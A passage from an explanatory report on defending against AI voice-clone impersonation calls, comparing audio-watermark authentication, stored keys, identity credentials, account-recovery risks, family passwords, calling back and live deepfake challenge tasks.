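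With 8% of bits wrong, a 511-bit message contains about 41 errors, which the error-correcting code can repair. White noise over a fifth of the signal lowered bit accuracy to 88.1%, or about 61 errors, which is too many to repair. If a message fails, the phone resends it with a stronger watermark. At the strength used for a third attempt, accuracy under the same noise was 92.5%, or about 38 errors.

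Errors are probably not spread evenly, although these averages assume they are. If each bit independently had a 92% chance of being right, only about 26% of 16-bit messages would arrive without an error. In the test, 67% did, so the errors must have come in clusters. A cluster can ruin one message and leave others intact, and the researchers acknowledge that their design does not explicitly handle clusters.

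### Why the check takes a minute

At 25 bits a second, the two long messages take up most of the time. Every message also starts with 15 bits that help the other phone find where the message begins.

| Message | Sent by | Bits, including the first 15 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start signal | Anna's phone | 46 | 1.8 |
| Challenge | Ben's phone | 526 | 21.0 |
| Response | Anna's phone | 526 | 21.0 |
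| Finish signal | Ben's phone | 46 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 1,144 | 45.8 |

The 511-bit parts alone take 41 seconds. An exchange that succeeded on the first attempt took 54.8 seconds, and most of the extra nine seconds probably come from fixed pauses that the researchers added to keep the phones aligned. The paper's headline average of 63 seconds includes retries. Repeating one failed message added 2 to 26 seconds, depending on the message, and the slowest run took 106 seconds.

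The check succeeded within three attempts in 99.2% of runs on clean audio and in about 95% or more of runs with noise, echo or filtering applied to a fifth of the signal. On clean audio, 86% of runs succeeded on the first attempt. No caller without the secret passed, as expected, since a random guess at a 128-bit response has about a 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion chance of being correct.

The success rates are less certain because the researchers used recorded telephone conversations and simulated the distortions. They did not test the system on live calls, where real mobile codecs might remove the watermark. Phone makers generally prevent apps from altering the sound of a mobile call, so they would probably have to build the system into their phones themselves.

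An ordinary conversation may not provide suitable sound when the phones need it. The challenge travels in Ben's speech and the response in Anna's, so each side has to supply about 21 seconds of sound at the right time. Many of the first-attempt failures occurred during silence, long low-pitched vowels or steady background noise. If a father listens quietly while his daughter explains what has happened, his phone has very little speech to hide a challenge in.

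### What the check would do for Ben

If an impostor spoofs Anna's number, Ben's phone can look up the secret stored for her, wait for the start signal and warn Ben when none arrives. The check would also stop a thief who had moved Anna's number to his own SIM card, because he would lack her secret even if his calls carried an A-level signature. Someone with her unlocked phone would still pass the check.

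The warning would sometimes be wrong. At a success rate of 99.2%, one genuine call in 125 fails, so if Anna rang every day, Ben would get a false warning about every four months. At 95%, he would get one about every three weeks. He could call her back each time.

The system requires both people on the call to have it and to have exchanged a secret earlier, so it cannot distinguish Anna on a borrowed phone from an impostor on an unknown number. It also does not apply to video meetings that people join through a link.

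Ben could keep the caller talking for the minute it takes to get a result, since arranging a bank transfer takes much longer. But if he believes that someone is holding his daughter, a minute is a long time, and the caller can use it to frighten him and explain why the check will fail. AuthentiCall can warn him before he picks up.

The proof also goes only from the caller to the person who answers. If Ben becomes suspicious and calls Anna's number himself, his phone proves its identity to whoever answers but gets no proof in return. AuthentiCall authenticates both sides.

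### Speaking after the check

The researchers assume that an attacker cannot compromise a phone company or hijack a call in progress, and that the line faithfully carries sound from one end to the other. If those assumptions were false, the attacker could probably let the real caller pass the check and then take her place.

Suppose Anna calls Ben, but Mallory has diverted the call to herself. Mallory then calls Ben, displays Anna's number and joins the two calls. The start signal, challenge and response are all sent as sound, so she can relay them without understanding them, provided they survive two connections. Ben's phone receives the correct response and reports success. Mallory then mutes Anna and continues in a clone of Anna's voice. The response depends only on the secret and the challenge, and no step in the published exchange links it to what the caller says later.

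Most fraudsters cannot divert a call inside the network, but Mallory might get the same result with a text message. She could pose as Ben, claim to have a new number and ask Anna to ring it. If Anna saves that number under Ben's name and her phone uses his secret for it, she will place the call that Mallory needs. Mallory could not simply ring Anna, because the phone that receives a call sends the challenge rather than answering one.

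The text-message trick has a fairly simple remedy. Anna's phone could include the number she dialled in its calculation, and Ben's phone could include its own number. The results would then differ if she had dialled Mallory. This would not help if Anna dialled Ben's real number and Mallory diverted the call.

The phones would have to keep checking the speech to catch the switch of speakers. Repeating the challenge would force Mallory to bring Anna's sound back for each response, but each check takes about a minute, so she would have plenty of time to speak in between. AuthentiCall's digests could expose her within seconds, but they require 512 bits for every second of speech, about 20 times as much as *CallShield* can hide in that second.

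## Linking a key to a person, and lost or stolen accounts

A stored key protects Ben only if it was Anna's when his phone saved it and she still controls it. Signatures and logs cannot establish either condition. Someone has to link the key to her at first contact, and that link has to remain valid over the years, even when she loses phones or forgets codes.

Even the makers of secure apps blur the difference between checking that keys match and knowing who holds them. Signal's *What is a safety number?* warns that the number does not verify anyone's identity, but later says that if two people's numbers match, "you can be sure that you are communicating with the right person". That is true only if Ben already knows that the other phone is Anna's.

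### Meeting in person

The most reliable way for Ben to link a key to Anna is still to meet her and scan the code on her phone. Nobody else has to vouch for her, or even learn that the two are in contact. The scan doesn't prove her legal name. If a woman gave Ben a false name, scanning her code would only let his phone recognise her as the same woman next time.

When a group exchanges keys, people also have to decide who belongs. Putz and colleagues, who built PairSonic, assume that participants will count the group correctly and reject outsiders, because technology alone cannot make that decision. If seven relatives exchange keys at a crowded wedding and an eighth phone joins, one of the relatives has to notice the extra phone.

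Scanning also takes some effort. Android Authority's *New Google Messages features make it harder for scammers to fool you* (2025) describes the menus that lead to Google's Key Verifier and predicts that most people won't take the time to scan once per contact, let alone more than once.

### Introductions by friends

If Anna lives on another continent, Ben may know someone who has seen her recently and can vouch for her key. Phil Zimmermann built this kind of vouching into PGP in the early 1990s and called it a web of trust. For example, Ben's cousin Carla might check Anna's key in person and sign it with her own key. If Ben has already checked Carla's key and trusts her to be careful, his software accepts Anna's key too.

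Ben has to judge whether Carla's key is genuine and whether she checks other people's keys properly. GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, lets him grade how far he trusts her checking. By default, it accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it, and if the chain of signatures from Ben's own key to that key is at most five steps long. Reliability falls quickly as chains get longer. If each of five links has a 95% chance of being sound, there is only a 77% chance that all five are.

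The web of trust never spread far beyond technical users. Published signatures reveal who knows whom, and for years anybody could add a signature to anybody's key. In 2019, vandals attached so many junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers that some software could no longer handle those keys.

Later systems use other kinds of introduction. Yadav and colleagues describe Keybase, a directory that links people's keys to their social media accounts. Years of posts replace a friend's signature, but somebody still has to judge whether the account belongs to the right person. Song and Kwon's method avoids public signatures and compares keys with those on mutual contacts' phones. If Ben's key for Anna matches the one on Carla's phone, he still doesn't know whether Carla ever checked it.

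An impostor with a cloned voice can also trick someone into vouching for the wrong key. Carla might vouch for a new key because a caller who sounded like Anna read out its fingerprint. If the call was fake, everyone who relies on Carla now has the wrong key as well.

### Government identity wallets

An identity wallet is an app that holds credentials from an authority such as a passport office. A 2024 EU regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. Several US states issue mobile driving licences, which work similarly.

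Suppose Anna's licence lists her name, birth date, address and photograph. The authority adds a random number to each item and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes together with a public key from her phone. To prove only her name, the phone sends the name, its random number and the signed list. The recipient hashes the name with its random number and looks for the result in the list. The random numbers keep the other items secret, because without them anyone with the list could find Anna's birth date by hashing all 36,525 dates in a century. The phone also signs a new challenge with its private key, so a copy of the licence is useless on another phone.

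Ben knows his daughter Anna's full name and birthday, so a namesake would be unlikely to fool him. He would need this proof only once, because his phone could then store the key Anna uses for calls. But Anna's signature would have to cover that key. Otherwise, an impostor could set up a fake car-rental page that asks for her licence, pass Ben's challenge to her through it, and send her valid answer back to Ben. The EU regulation provides for two people's wallets to authenticate each other, but no major calling app seems to use this yet.

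### Proof of being human

Some credentials deliberately leave out the name. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way for people to show online services that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, for example after they appeared in person, which an AI cannot do. The holder would then use a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could connect the pseudonyms.

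This could stop one operator from running a thousand fake accounts. It would not expose a fraudster who clones Anna's voice, because he is human too and can hold a valid credential.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World ID became available to all of Zoom's business customers in October 2026.

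The Zoom version uses a tool called Deep Face, which compares three pictures: a frame from the video call, the Orb's photograph and a selfie taken on the user's phone. ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation* reports that a "Verified Human" badge appears on the person's video if the three match. Hosts can require the check before anyone enters the meeting or request one during it. According to Zoom, the other participants receive no data from the check.

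Deep Face could help Ben more than a personhood credential alone, because it ties the face on the screen to a living person. An impostor using a live deepfake of Anna's face should fail the check, since his selfie and Orb photograph show someone else. He could pass with his own face, but Ben would see that he wasn't his daughter. A new employee who has never seen the finance director is less protected, because he might trust the badge shown for an enrolled stranger who had typed in the director's name.

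Enrolment is the main obstacle. World offers to put its iris-scanning Orbs in clients' offices, but The Next Web (2026) reports regulatory action against the system in Spain, Germany, the Philippines and several other countries. Torpey found that some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their crypto arms, had bought World's digital currency, so early adoption is weak evidence of demand.

| Link | Who vouches | What others learn | Who is left out | What Ben can conclude |
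|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Ben himself | Nothing | People who cannot meet | The key belongs to the person he met |
| Introduction | Mutual friends | Often, who knows whom | People with few shared contacts | A friend believes the key is Anna's |
| Government wallet | A state | The details Anna chooses to show | People without papers or a suitable phone | The holder has a certain legal name |
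| Personhood credential | The issuer | A pseudonym | Anyone the issuer cannot or will not enrol | The holder is human |
| Deep Face | World | A badge | People without access to an Orb, or unwilling to use one | The face on screen belongs to an enrolled human |

For relatives, a meeting is the best of these methods, and an introduction by someone careful is second best. A wallet is more useful to people who know each other's legal names but have never met, such as a landlord and a new tenant.

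### How a genuine key ends up in the wrong hands

Even if Ben scanned Anna's key himself, a thief can later use it or replace it. In a SIM swap, the thief persuades or bribes a phone company to move Anna's number to his own SIM card. He then receives her calls and text messages, including the code that a calling app sends to confirm her number. With that code, he may be able to register her account on his phone. The app creates new keys when he does this, so Ben's app can at least alert Ben that Anna's key has changed.

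An attacker can get the same code from Anna herself by phishing, which means tricking people into giving access away. The attacker typically poses as Signal's support staff, warns her of suspicious activity and asks for the code and her PIN. Another method is to trick her into linking the attacker's device to her account, as she would link her own laptop. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that a full takeover locks the owner out, whereas after linking, both she and the attacker have access.

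Victims often don't notice that an attacker has linked a device to their account, according to Techzine's *Mass attack by Russian hackers on Dutch military personnel and civil servants*. Ben is even less likely to notice. Techlore explains that linked devices on Signal share the phone's keys, so the safety number does not change.

According to the FBI and CISA, hackers associated with Russian intelligence used both methods in a worldwide campaign and had gained access to thousands of accounts by March 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) confirms that Dutch government employees were among the victims. *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Amnesty International's security experts found more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database for January, a count of targets rather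 than successful attacks. In Germany, the victims reportedly included two ministers and the president of the Bundestag, the national parliament.

The attackers also read their victims' contact lists and messaged the people on them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, responded by announcing extra warnings for first messages from unknown numbers. The warnings should help against fake support accounts, but not against a message from a friend's hijacked account.

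By June, the FBI had seized 26 web addresses connected with the campaign, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind them, according to Bernhard (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*. The attempts continued in November, when about half a dozen journalists received Signal messages in the name of a German colleague. The messages included a link that looked like a video meeting invitation but was meant to get them to add a device to their Telegram accounts. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, also describes a French lawyer who received a message that seemed to come from a good friend with whom he often discussed politics. It is unclear whether any of these attempts succeeded.

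These hackers wanted information, but ordinary criminals use hijacked accounts to get money. The Express Tribune's *Experts urge regular phone updates amid surge in WhatsApp account hijacking* (2026) describes hijackers who imitate their victims and ask the victims' contacts for money. Hijackers don't necessarily need a password, since one WhatsApp scam worked entirely through linked devices, according to Mascellino's *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (2026). MacSouverain's *Signal, WhatsApp, l'intrus passe par tes appareils liés* (2026) reports that German investigators have also added devices to suspects' accounts.

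Malware attacks the phone that holds the keys. From 29 October 2026, Apple warned German politicians about possible spyware on their iPhones (Hesse, 2026, *Apple meldet mögliche Spionageangriffe auf deutsche Politiker*). Germany's cybersecurity office urged recipients to assume that attackers had compromised their devices (Paganini, 2026, *Apple’s spyware notifications reach the Bundestag*). ZDFheute's *Hackerangriff mit Spyware* reports that the digital minister confirmed infections on government members' devices.

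A thief can also do without any technical skill, by grabbing Anna's phone while it is unlocked or forcing her to unlock it.

### How often keys change for harmless reasons

Most key changes are harmless, but nobody seems to have published how often a typical contact's key changes.

For their performance estimates, Yadav and colleagues assumed that up to 1% of users add or change a key each day. If each of these events caused a warning, someone with 60 contacts would see up to about 220 warnings a year, compared with the roughly 20 expected from new phones alone.

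The closest thing to a measurement of how often key-change warnings occur is WhatsApp's figure of tens of thousands of key changes a minute. If the number is 20,000, that is about 29 million a day, or roughly 1% of WhatsApp's two to three billion users. But a log also has to record new accounts and newly linked computers, which need not cause warnings, so the rate of warnings is probably well below 1% a day.

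Switching to a new phone doesn't always cause a warning. Signal can transfer an account directly between two phones with the same operating system, and Techlore explains that the identity keys move with it. If more people did this, the remaining warnings would be more informative. But the transfer requires the old phone, so it cannot help Anna if hers is lost or stolen.

### Ways back into an account

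Anna needs some way to recover her account, and a thief can try to use it too. Four common methods make different compromises.

A registration PIN protects against SIM swaps. If Anna turns on Signal's registration lock, someone who takes over her number also needs her PIN to register her account. Signal cannot reset a forgotten PIN, but the lock expires after seven days of inactivity, so Anna can eventually get back in. A SIM swapper could also get in if her account stayed inactive for that long.

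The PIN can also make recovery easier. According to Signal, the app on some phones stores a token in the user's cloud storage that, together with the PIN, can replace the text-message code. Anna can then return to her account without waiting for a text, but the PIN becomes more valuable to a thief who has already broken into her cloud storage.

A backup key lets Anna restore her messages without asking anyone, if she kept the key somewhere safe. However, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that attackers have begun asking Signal users for their backup recovery keys. A stolen key stays valid even if the victim creates a new account with the same number, so the attacker could take over that account too. Anna can prevent this by generating a new recovery key, but she cannot take back a backup that the attacker has already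 downloaded.

Recovery by chosen friends avoids relying on one person or one piece of paper. Anna's phone can split a secret among three friends so that any two can restore it, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a toy version, the secret is 6, and the phone keeps only remainders after division by 11. It picks a random number, 4, and computes one share for each friend:

- Carla gets 6 + 4 × 1 = 10.
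- David gets 6 + 4 × 2 = 14, which leaves 3.
- Elif gets 6 + 4 × 3 = 18, which leaves 7.

Carla and David can subtract her share from his to get −7, then add 11 to get the random number, 4. Subtracting 4 from Carla's share, 10, gives the secret, 6. Carla can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone, because any secret from 0 to 10 could have produced it.

The mathematics protects the secret from a single dishonest friend, but the friends still have to decide whether the person asking for their shares is Anna. If they decide over the phone, an impostor with her cloned voice has to fool two people instead of one. That may not be much harder if Carla is convinced first and tells David she has just spoken to Anna. Requiring Anna to visit in person would solve this, but she could not do that while stranded abroad.

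Waiting periods give the owner time to object. When an iPhone with Apple's Stolen Device Protection is away from familiar places, its user must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour, and pass a second scan before changing the Apple account password. A wait works against remote thieves only if Anna hears of the attempt through a channel they don't control. But if she has to wait a week to get back into her old account and opens a new one in the meantime, she will call Ben from an unknown account, just as an impostor would.

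A better compromise might be to let Anna back into her account quickly but show her contacts a notice of the recovery for a week. Ben could still chat with her, and he would have a reason to check before sending money. Like other key warnings, the notice would usually have a harmless cause, so it should appear on the call screen, where Ben could see it when she asked for money.

### The right key and the right voice

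In the worst case, an impostor has both Anna's account and a clone of her voice. Suppose he has linked a laptop to her Signal account. According to Techlore, Signal can copy her message history to a newly linked device, including the last 45 days of media. He can then read her messages with Ben, and he may also have voice messages he can use to clone her voice.

An impostor calls Ben from his daughter's account. Ben's phone finds the right key, which matches the public log because the log shows only which key belongs to the account. Ben hears what sounds like his daughter and asks what she cooked on Sunday. The impostor answers correctly because he can see the photograph of it that she sent Ben.

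What could still expose him depends on how he got in:

| How the impostor got access | Key warning on Ben's phone | Who can answer if Ben calls back in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Linked a device to Anna's Signal account | None | Anna or the impostor |
| Registered her account on his phone | Changed key | The impostor |
| Stole her unlocked phone | None | The impostor |
| Infected her phone with spyware | None | Usually Anna |
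| Forced Anna to make the call | None | Anna, with the impostor beside her |

With a linked device, Anna still has her phone, and it should ring when Ben calls back. She can also find the laptop in her list of linked devices and remove it. Signal now allows several phones and tablets on one account (Bada, 2026, *Signal permet enfin de lier plusieurs téléphones et tablettes*), which may make that list harder to read.

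After a full takeover, Anna usually knows something is wrong because she has lost access, but she can't warn Ben through the account. Yadav and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a server gives out a false key for someone, and the victim has to contact her friends another way. A family group chat might help Ben notice the takeover. If Anna rejoins with a new account, two Annas may appear in the member list, which the Dutch intelligence services advise treating as a possible sign of a takeover. They also warn that attackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" to avoid attention. Signal notifies the group when an account is renamed this way, but not when someone really deletes their account.

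Ben's safest response is to reach Anna through a channel the theft did not affect. Her ordinary phone number would work if the impostor had only linked a laptop to her account, but not after a SIM swap or the theft of her phone. Her partner's phone or a landline at work would be better.

A voice detector could also catch the clone, as long as the impostor speaks instead of sending text messages.

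App makers could close part of the gap by showing Ben that the call comes from a laptop added yesterday, not from the phone Anna has used for three years. Her phone could also hold a second key that it never shares with linked devices and uses only after scanning her face or fingerprint. If Ben became suspicious, his app could request a signature with that key. An impostor at the laptop could not provide one, and a thief with the unlocked phone would usually fail too, unless he knew the passcode and could register his own fingerprint. The caller could still claim that the phone was broken, so Ben would have to refuse to send money until the check succeeded.

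None of these measures works if someone is forcing Anna to speak, because the key, the voice and the fingerprint are all hers and every check correctly identifies her. Only Anna can tell Ben that she is in trouble, for example with a phrase they agreed on beforehand and never typed into a phone.

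## Family passwords, calling back and live challenges

Ben can also check a caller without an app, a public log or help from a phone company. He can ask for a family password, hang up and ring Anna's saved number, or ask the caller to do something that cloning software handles badly. These checks work on any phone, and he can use them when a cloned voice comes from an unknown number, the case a stored key handles worst. But he has to remember to use them, possibly while the caller is frightening him.

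### What a family password proves

A family password is a shared secret that family members memorize. A caller who says it either belongs to the family or got it from someone who does, however convincing the voice is. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends agreeing on one. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) reports similar advice from Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, the police in Shizuoka, Japan, and Hong Kong's Investor and Financial Education Council.

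Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* suggests that relatives ask callers for a password, as an email log-in page does. The person answering can give the password away by accident. If an impostor calls Ben in Anna's voice, sobbing, and Ben asks, "Is this a blue tortoise call?", he has revealed the word. The head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, told CBS News that some victims had said the word before the caller did. The family therefore needs a rule that the caller says the word and the person who answers never does.

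A fixed family password can also leak without anyone noticing. A stranger may overhear it, or someone who hijacks an account may find it in old messages, which is why Age UK's *AI scams* warns people never to share it by text or online. An impostor can then use it until the family changes it.

Some families will choose a word that is easy to guess, such as the dog's name. Germain (2026), in *The secret codewords that scammers hate*, recommends inside jokes, which outsiders are unlikely to know. But a word the family needs once in ten years is easy to forget. Figures on how many families have a password, or could recall it in an emergency, are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns the personal questions that websites used for resetting passwords. In *It's No Secret* (2009), Stuart Schechter, A. J. Bernheim Brush and Serge Egelman found that people forgot 20% of their own answers within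 six months, and that acquaintances they would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers.

If a relative forgets the password, WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, suggests calling back on their saved number or asking something only the family would know. An impostor will also claim to have forgotten it, so the password gives no protection if the person answering gives in to the caller's tears and skips these checks.

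### Codes that change

Authenticator apps, which people use to log in to websites, can replace the fixed word with a code that soon expires. Each phone stores the same secret key and counts the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970. The app combines the key and the count with HMAC, the keyed hash that *CallShield* also uses, and shortens the result to six digits. At 08:00 UTC on 15 January 2027, 1,800,000,000 seconds will have passed, so the count will be 60,000,000. If their clocks are accurate, both phones will show the same code for the next 30 seconds.

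Schneier on Security's *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025) describes a web page that creates such a key for two people sitting at the same computer. In November 2026, the blogger Terence Eden proposed sharing one key among a whole family. The person who answers asks the caller for the first three digits, and the caller then asks for the last three, so each shows they know the code without saying all of it. An impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing three digits, which Eden considers acceptable.

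When a family shares one key, a brother can pose as his sister, and a thief with one relative's unlocked phone can pose as anyone in the family. Separate keys for each pair would stop relatives from posing as each other, but a large family would need a lot of them. Eden also acknowledges that after the check, "You have verified the code, but not the person."

Fraudsters can still relay codes that expire. One can ring Ben as Anna while an accomplice rings Anna as Ben. When Ben asks for the first three digits, the accomplice asks Anna for them, and the first fraudster repeats her answer to Ben. They get the last three from Ben in the same way. This requires two cloned voices and good timing, but both relatives end up believing the check has succeeded. A signed key exchange resists this attack because Anna's phone signs the numbers that set up one particular call, whereas spoken digits are valid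 on any call.

Someone who has lost their phone can't use it to look up a rotating code. A commenter on Schneier's blog gave the example of a traveller whose belongings have all been stolen. The traveller could still use a memorised word, so a family that uses rotating codes has a reason to keep a word as well.

Anna and Ben could instead memorise a question and an absurd answer. Asking the question doesn't reveal the answer, but an impostor could hang up, ring Anna in Ben's voice and ask her the same question. Her answer would be no use to the impostor if Ben never asked the same question twice, but the family would then need a supply of questions, and most people would struggle to remember more than a few.

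It is hard to get people to use even simple tools. The developer of a free Android app for confirming relatives' identities writes in *Weekend project* (2026) that he will probably never put it in Google's app store unless he can convince a few friends and family to try it.

### Why calling back works

If an impostor calls Ben using Anna's spoofed number, Ben can hang up and dial the number himself. His carrier passes the call to Anna's carrier, which finds her phone using its record of which SIM card the number belongs to. Spoofing doesn't change that record, so the call goes to Anna instead of the impostor. Ben only needs to have saved her number, and doesn't have to judge a voice or remember a password.

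The Trapp family, near San Francisco, avoided a loss by becoming suspicious of a call and phoning their son. According to CyberGuy's *AI voice scams can clone your family’s voice*, the caller sounded like their son and said he had injured a pregnant woman in a car accident. People posing as police told his mother to withdraw $15,000 for a courier who was already on the way.

Calling back fails if a thief has Anna's phone or number, or has tricked her into dialling a code that forwards her calls to him. An ordinary phone call still reaches her if he has hijacked only her messaging account. Such hijackings are common. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, a survey of 4,682 American adults, 14% said a scammer had taken over and used one of their social media accounts.

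The problem can also be Ben's own phone. FakeCall, a malicious Android program aimed at bank customers in South Korea, takes over the dialling app. It can connect a call to the fraudsters while the screen shows the bank's real number. On some older landlines, a caller who stays on the line can keep the connection open after the other person hangs up, then play a dial tone so that person thinks they are making a new call. Ben can avoid both problems by using a different phone.

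In a slower attack, the fraudster first persuades the victim to replace a relative's saved number. Eden describes the familiar text message in which someone posing as a child claims to have broken their phone and asks a parent to save a new number. If Ben saves such a number for Anna, he will reach the fraudster when he later tries to call her back. Taiwan's police advise confirming such a message through the old number or other relatives.

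The most common problem is probably that Anna does not answer when Ben calls back. She may be asleep or on a plane, so Ben learns nothing from her silence, though it will seem to confirm a kidnapper's story. He can call her partner, her employer or a neighbour instead. This also works when Anna really has lost her phone, and it needs no arrangement in advance.

### Tasks that expose a live deepfake

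*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposes asking a suspicious caller to do something that is easy for a person but unlike the cloning software's training data. On video, the caller might turn around, press on their nose or hold a hand in front of their face. On the phone, they might hum a tune, whisper or repeat a phrase in a given rhythm. A voice converter trained on ordinary speech should produce obvious distortions when it attempts these sounds.

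Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, turned the idea into a system called D-CAPTCHA, after the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It plays a random task to the caller and makes four checks:

- The reply starts within about a second, which leaves no time to prepare a recording.
- It sounds realistic to a deepfake detector.
- It contains the requested task.
- The voice matches a sample taken just before the task, so the caller cannot simply switch off the cloning software.

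The researchers listed 28 possible tasks and tested nine, including singing, humming, coughing and talking while clapping. Twenty volunteers recorded genuine replies, and a voice converter called StarGANv2-VC turned them into fakes. The system classified 91–100% of replies correctly, depending on the task. The best ordinary detector was 71% accurate on speech without a task.

Much of the improvement probably came from the added checks, because the tasks did not consistently make fakes easier for the detectors to recognise. SpecRNet, the best detector on ordinary speech, did worse on all nine tasks. The voice comparison was also less reliable for humming and coughing, which reveal little about who is making the sound. An impostor could therefore switch off the cloning software, hum the tune himself and switch the software on again.

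A year later, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test with 20 tasks, 100 speakers and a newer voice converter, FreeVC. Six of the nine D-CAPTCHA tasks were no longer effective. Ten of the 20 tasks worked well enough to keep, and the table shows some of them.

| Task | Software's score | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 52.2% |
| Speak softly | 71% | 61.8% |
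| Speak in a high pitch | 86% | 84.5% |
| Whisper | 92% | 69.6% |
| Say foreign words | 97% | 58.5% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% |
| Talk over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% |

The software's score is the chance that it rated a random fake as more distorted than a random genuine recording, so guessing would give 50%. People judged a smaller set of especially convincing fakes mixed with an equal number of genuine recordings. Their accuracy averaged 72.6% across the ten tasks and ordinary speech. It rose to 79.4% when they saw the software's verdict, and to 84.5% when the software could overrule them if it was more confident. The software alone averaged 87.7% on the same set.

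Without that software, Ben has to judge by ear. Suppose he asks every caller who urgently wants money to cup a hand over their mouth. If one in five of these callers is a clone, and he judges 85% of clones and 85% of genuine callers correctly, about 1 in 24 of the callers he accepts would still be impostors, and about four in ten of those he rejects would be genuine. He might do better with a voice he knows, but the recordings in the test had not passed through a phone call, and noise suppression on a real call might remove the background music that made the most effective task work.

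### Later voices and faces

These results are best treated as a record of how older cloning tools performed. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning services, and a published repeat with 2026 tools is hard to find. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) concludes that clones made from a few seconds of audio can already deceive people and automatic voice checks, but it does not address tasks like these.

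Speech generators can now produce some of the sounds that once gave fakes away. ElevenLabs' v3, released in June 2025, can whisper and laugh on instruction. The company initially recommended its older models for live conversation, so an impostor might not have been able to use v3 to whisper on demand during a call.

Face cloning has improved in a similar way. Yasur and colleagues tested Avatarify, which animated a single photograph at 35 frames a second. The fake face looked realistic while the caller faced the camera and talked, but broke down when they did much else. Newer software can redraw the entire picture, including hands and objects, instead of animating one photograph. Decart's MirageLSD did this to live video in 2025, although the company designed it to change the look of a scene, not to copy a particular person. Asking a caller to put a hand in front of their face is therefore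 no longer a dependable test.

Mirsky argued that defenders would stay ahead because they can always add tasks, while an attacker has to train software for each one. Mittal and colleagues likewise expect that some task will always defeat a clone, because the software does not simulate the human vocal tract. But they attributed FreeVC's trouble with high voices to a shortage of such voices in its training data, which more data can fix. An impostor can also rehearse the well-known tasks, and Ben cannot know which ones still work. If a caller fails badly, Ben has good reason to hang up, but he should not send money just because a caller passed.

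### Compared with a stored key

| How the impostor calls | Family password | Calling back | Live task | Stored key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown number | Stops him unless the word has leaked | Reaches Anna if she can answer | May expose a clone | No earlier key to compare |
| Spoofed number | Stops him unless the word has leaked | Reaches Anna if she can answer | May expose a clone | No key on an ordinary phone call |
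| Taken-over account | Stops him unless the word is in her messages | Depends on what he controls | May expose a clone | Usual key, or a notice that it changed |
| Video meeting | Works if the participants share a word | Works if they have each other's numbers | May expose a clone, and prerecorded footage cannot respond | Usually none stored |
| Man in the middle | Fails, because Anna gives the right word | Works only if the new call avoids the attacker | Fails while he relays real voices | Exposes him if the first key was genuine |

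A password works across phones, apps and countries and takes one conversation to set up, but people have to remember it and keep it secret. People do not have to remember a key, and using it does not reveal it, but both people need the same app, and the key cannot verify calls made outside that app. Calling back requires neither a secret nor a shared app, though someone has to answer.

Stay Safe Online, the US National Cybersecurity Alliance's site, suggests that colleagues use a password too. In the Arup case, the employee could also have asked the supposed finance director to wave, and prerecorded footage would not have responded. But challenging a superior is awkward. Yasur and colleagues automated their checks partly because they expect many people to overlook signs of a fake to avoid rejecting someone they know.

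### When fear is greatest

There is a good case that families need nothing more elaborate. The Trapps needed only one phone call. Mittal and colleagues, despite having their own system, PITCH, to promote, write that calling back, staying calm and asking personal questions can often defeat calls that imitate a loved one. They designed PITCH mainly for call centres, which cannot ring back millions of customers.

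"Staying calm" is the difficult part. Deborah Del Mastro, the Californian mother in Arshad's report, got a call from a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying for help, told Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She rang her daughter only after failing to find her at the agreed meeting place, and learned that she had been at work all day. Del Mastro could have used the check that saved the Trapps at any time, but the caller kept her too frightened and busy to do so.

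A password would have been hard to use on that call, because the voice was gone within seconds. She could have told the man to get the word from her daughter, but a mother who believes the threat may not dare to. Some people would pay despite their doubts even without a kidnapper. In a survey of more than 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank, which encourages families to agree on a "safe phrase", 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange (CNN, 2024). Respondents were predicting their own actions while calm, so the true share could be higher or lower.

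The same survey found that 46% of respondents did not know such scams existed, and people who don't know that voices can be cloned are unlikely to check whether a caller is genuine. More than a quarter believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, though it would have been hard for them to be sure. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* says that the bank's own customers have not reported the problem.

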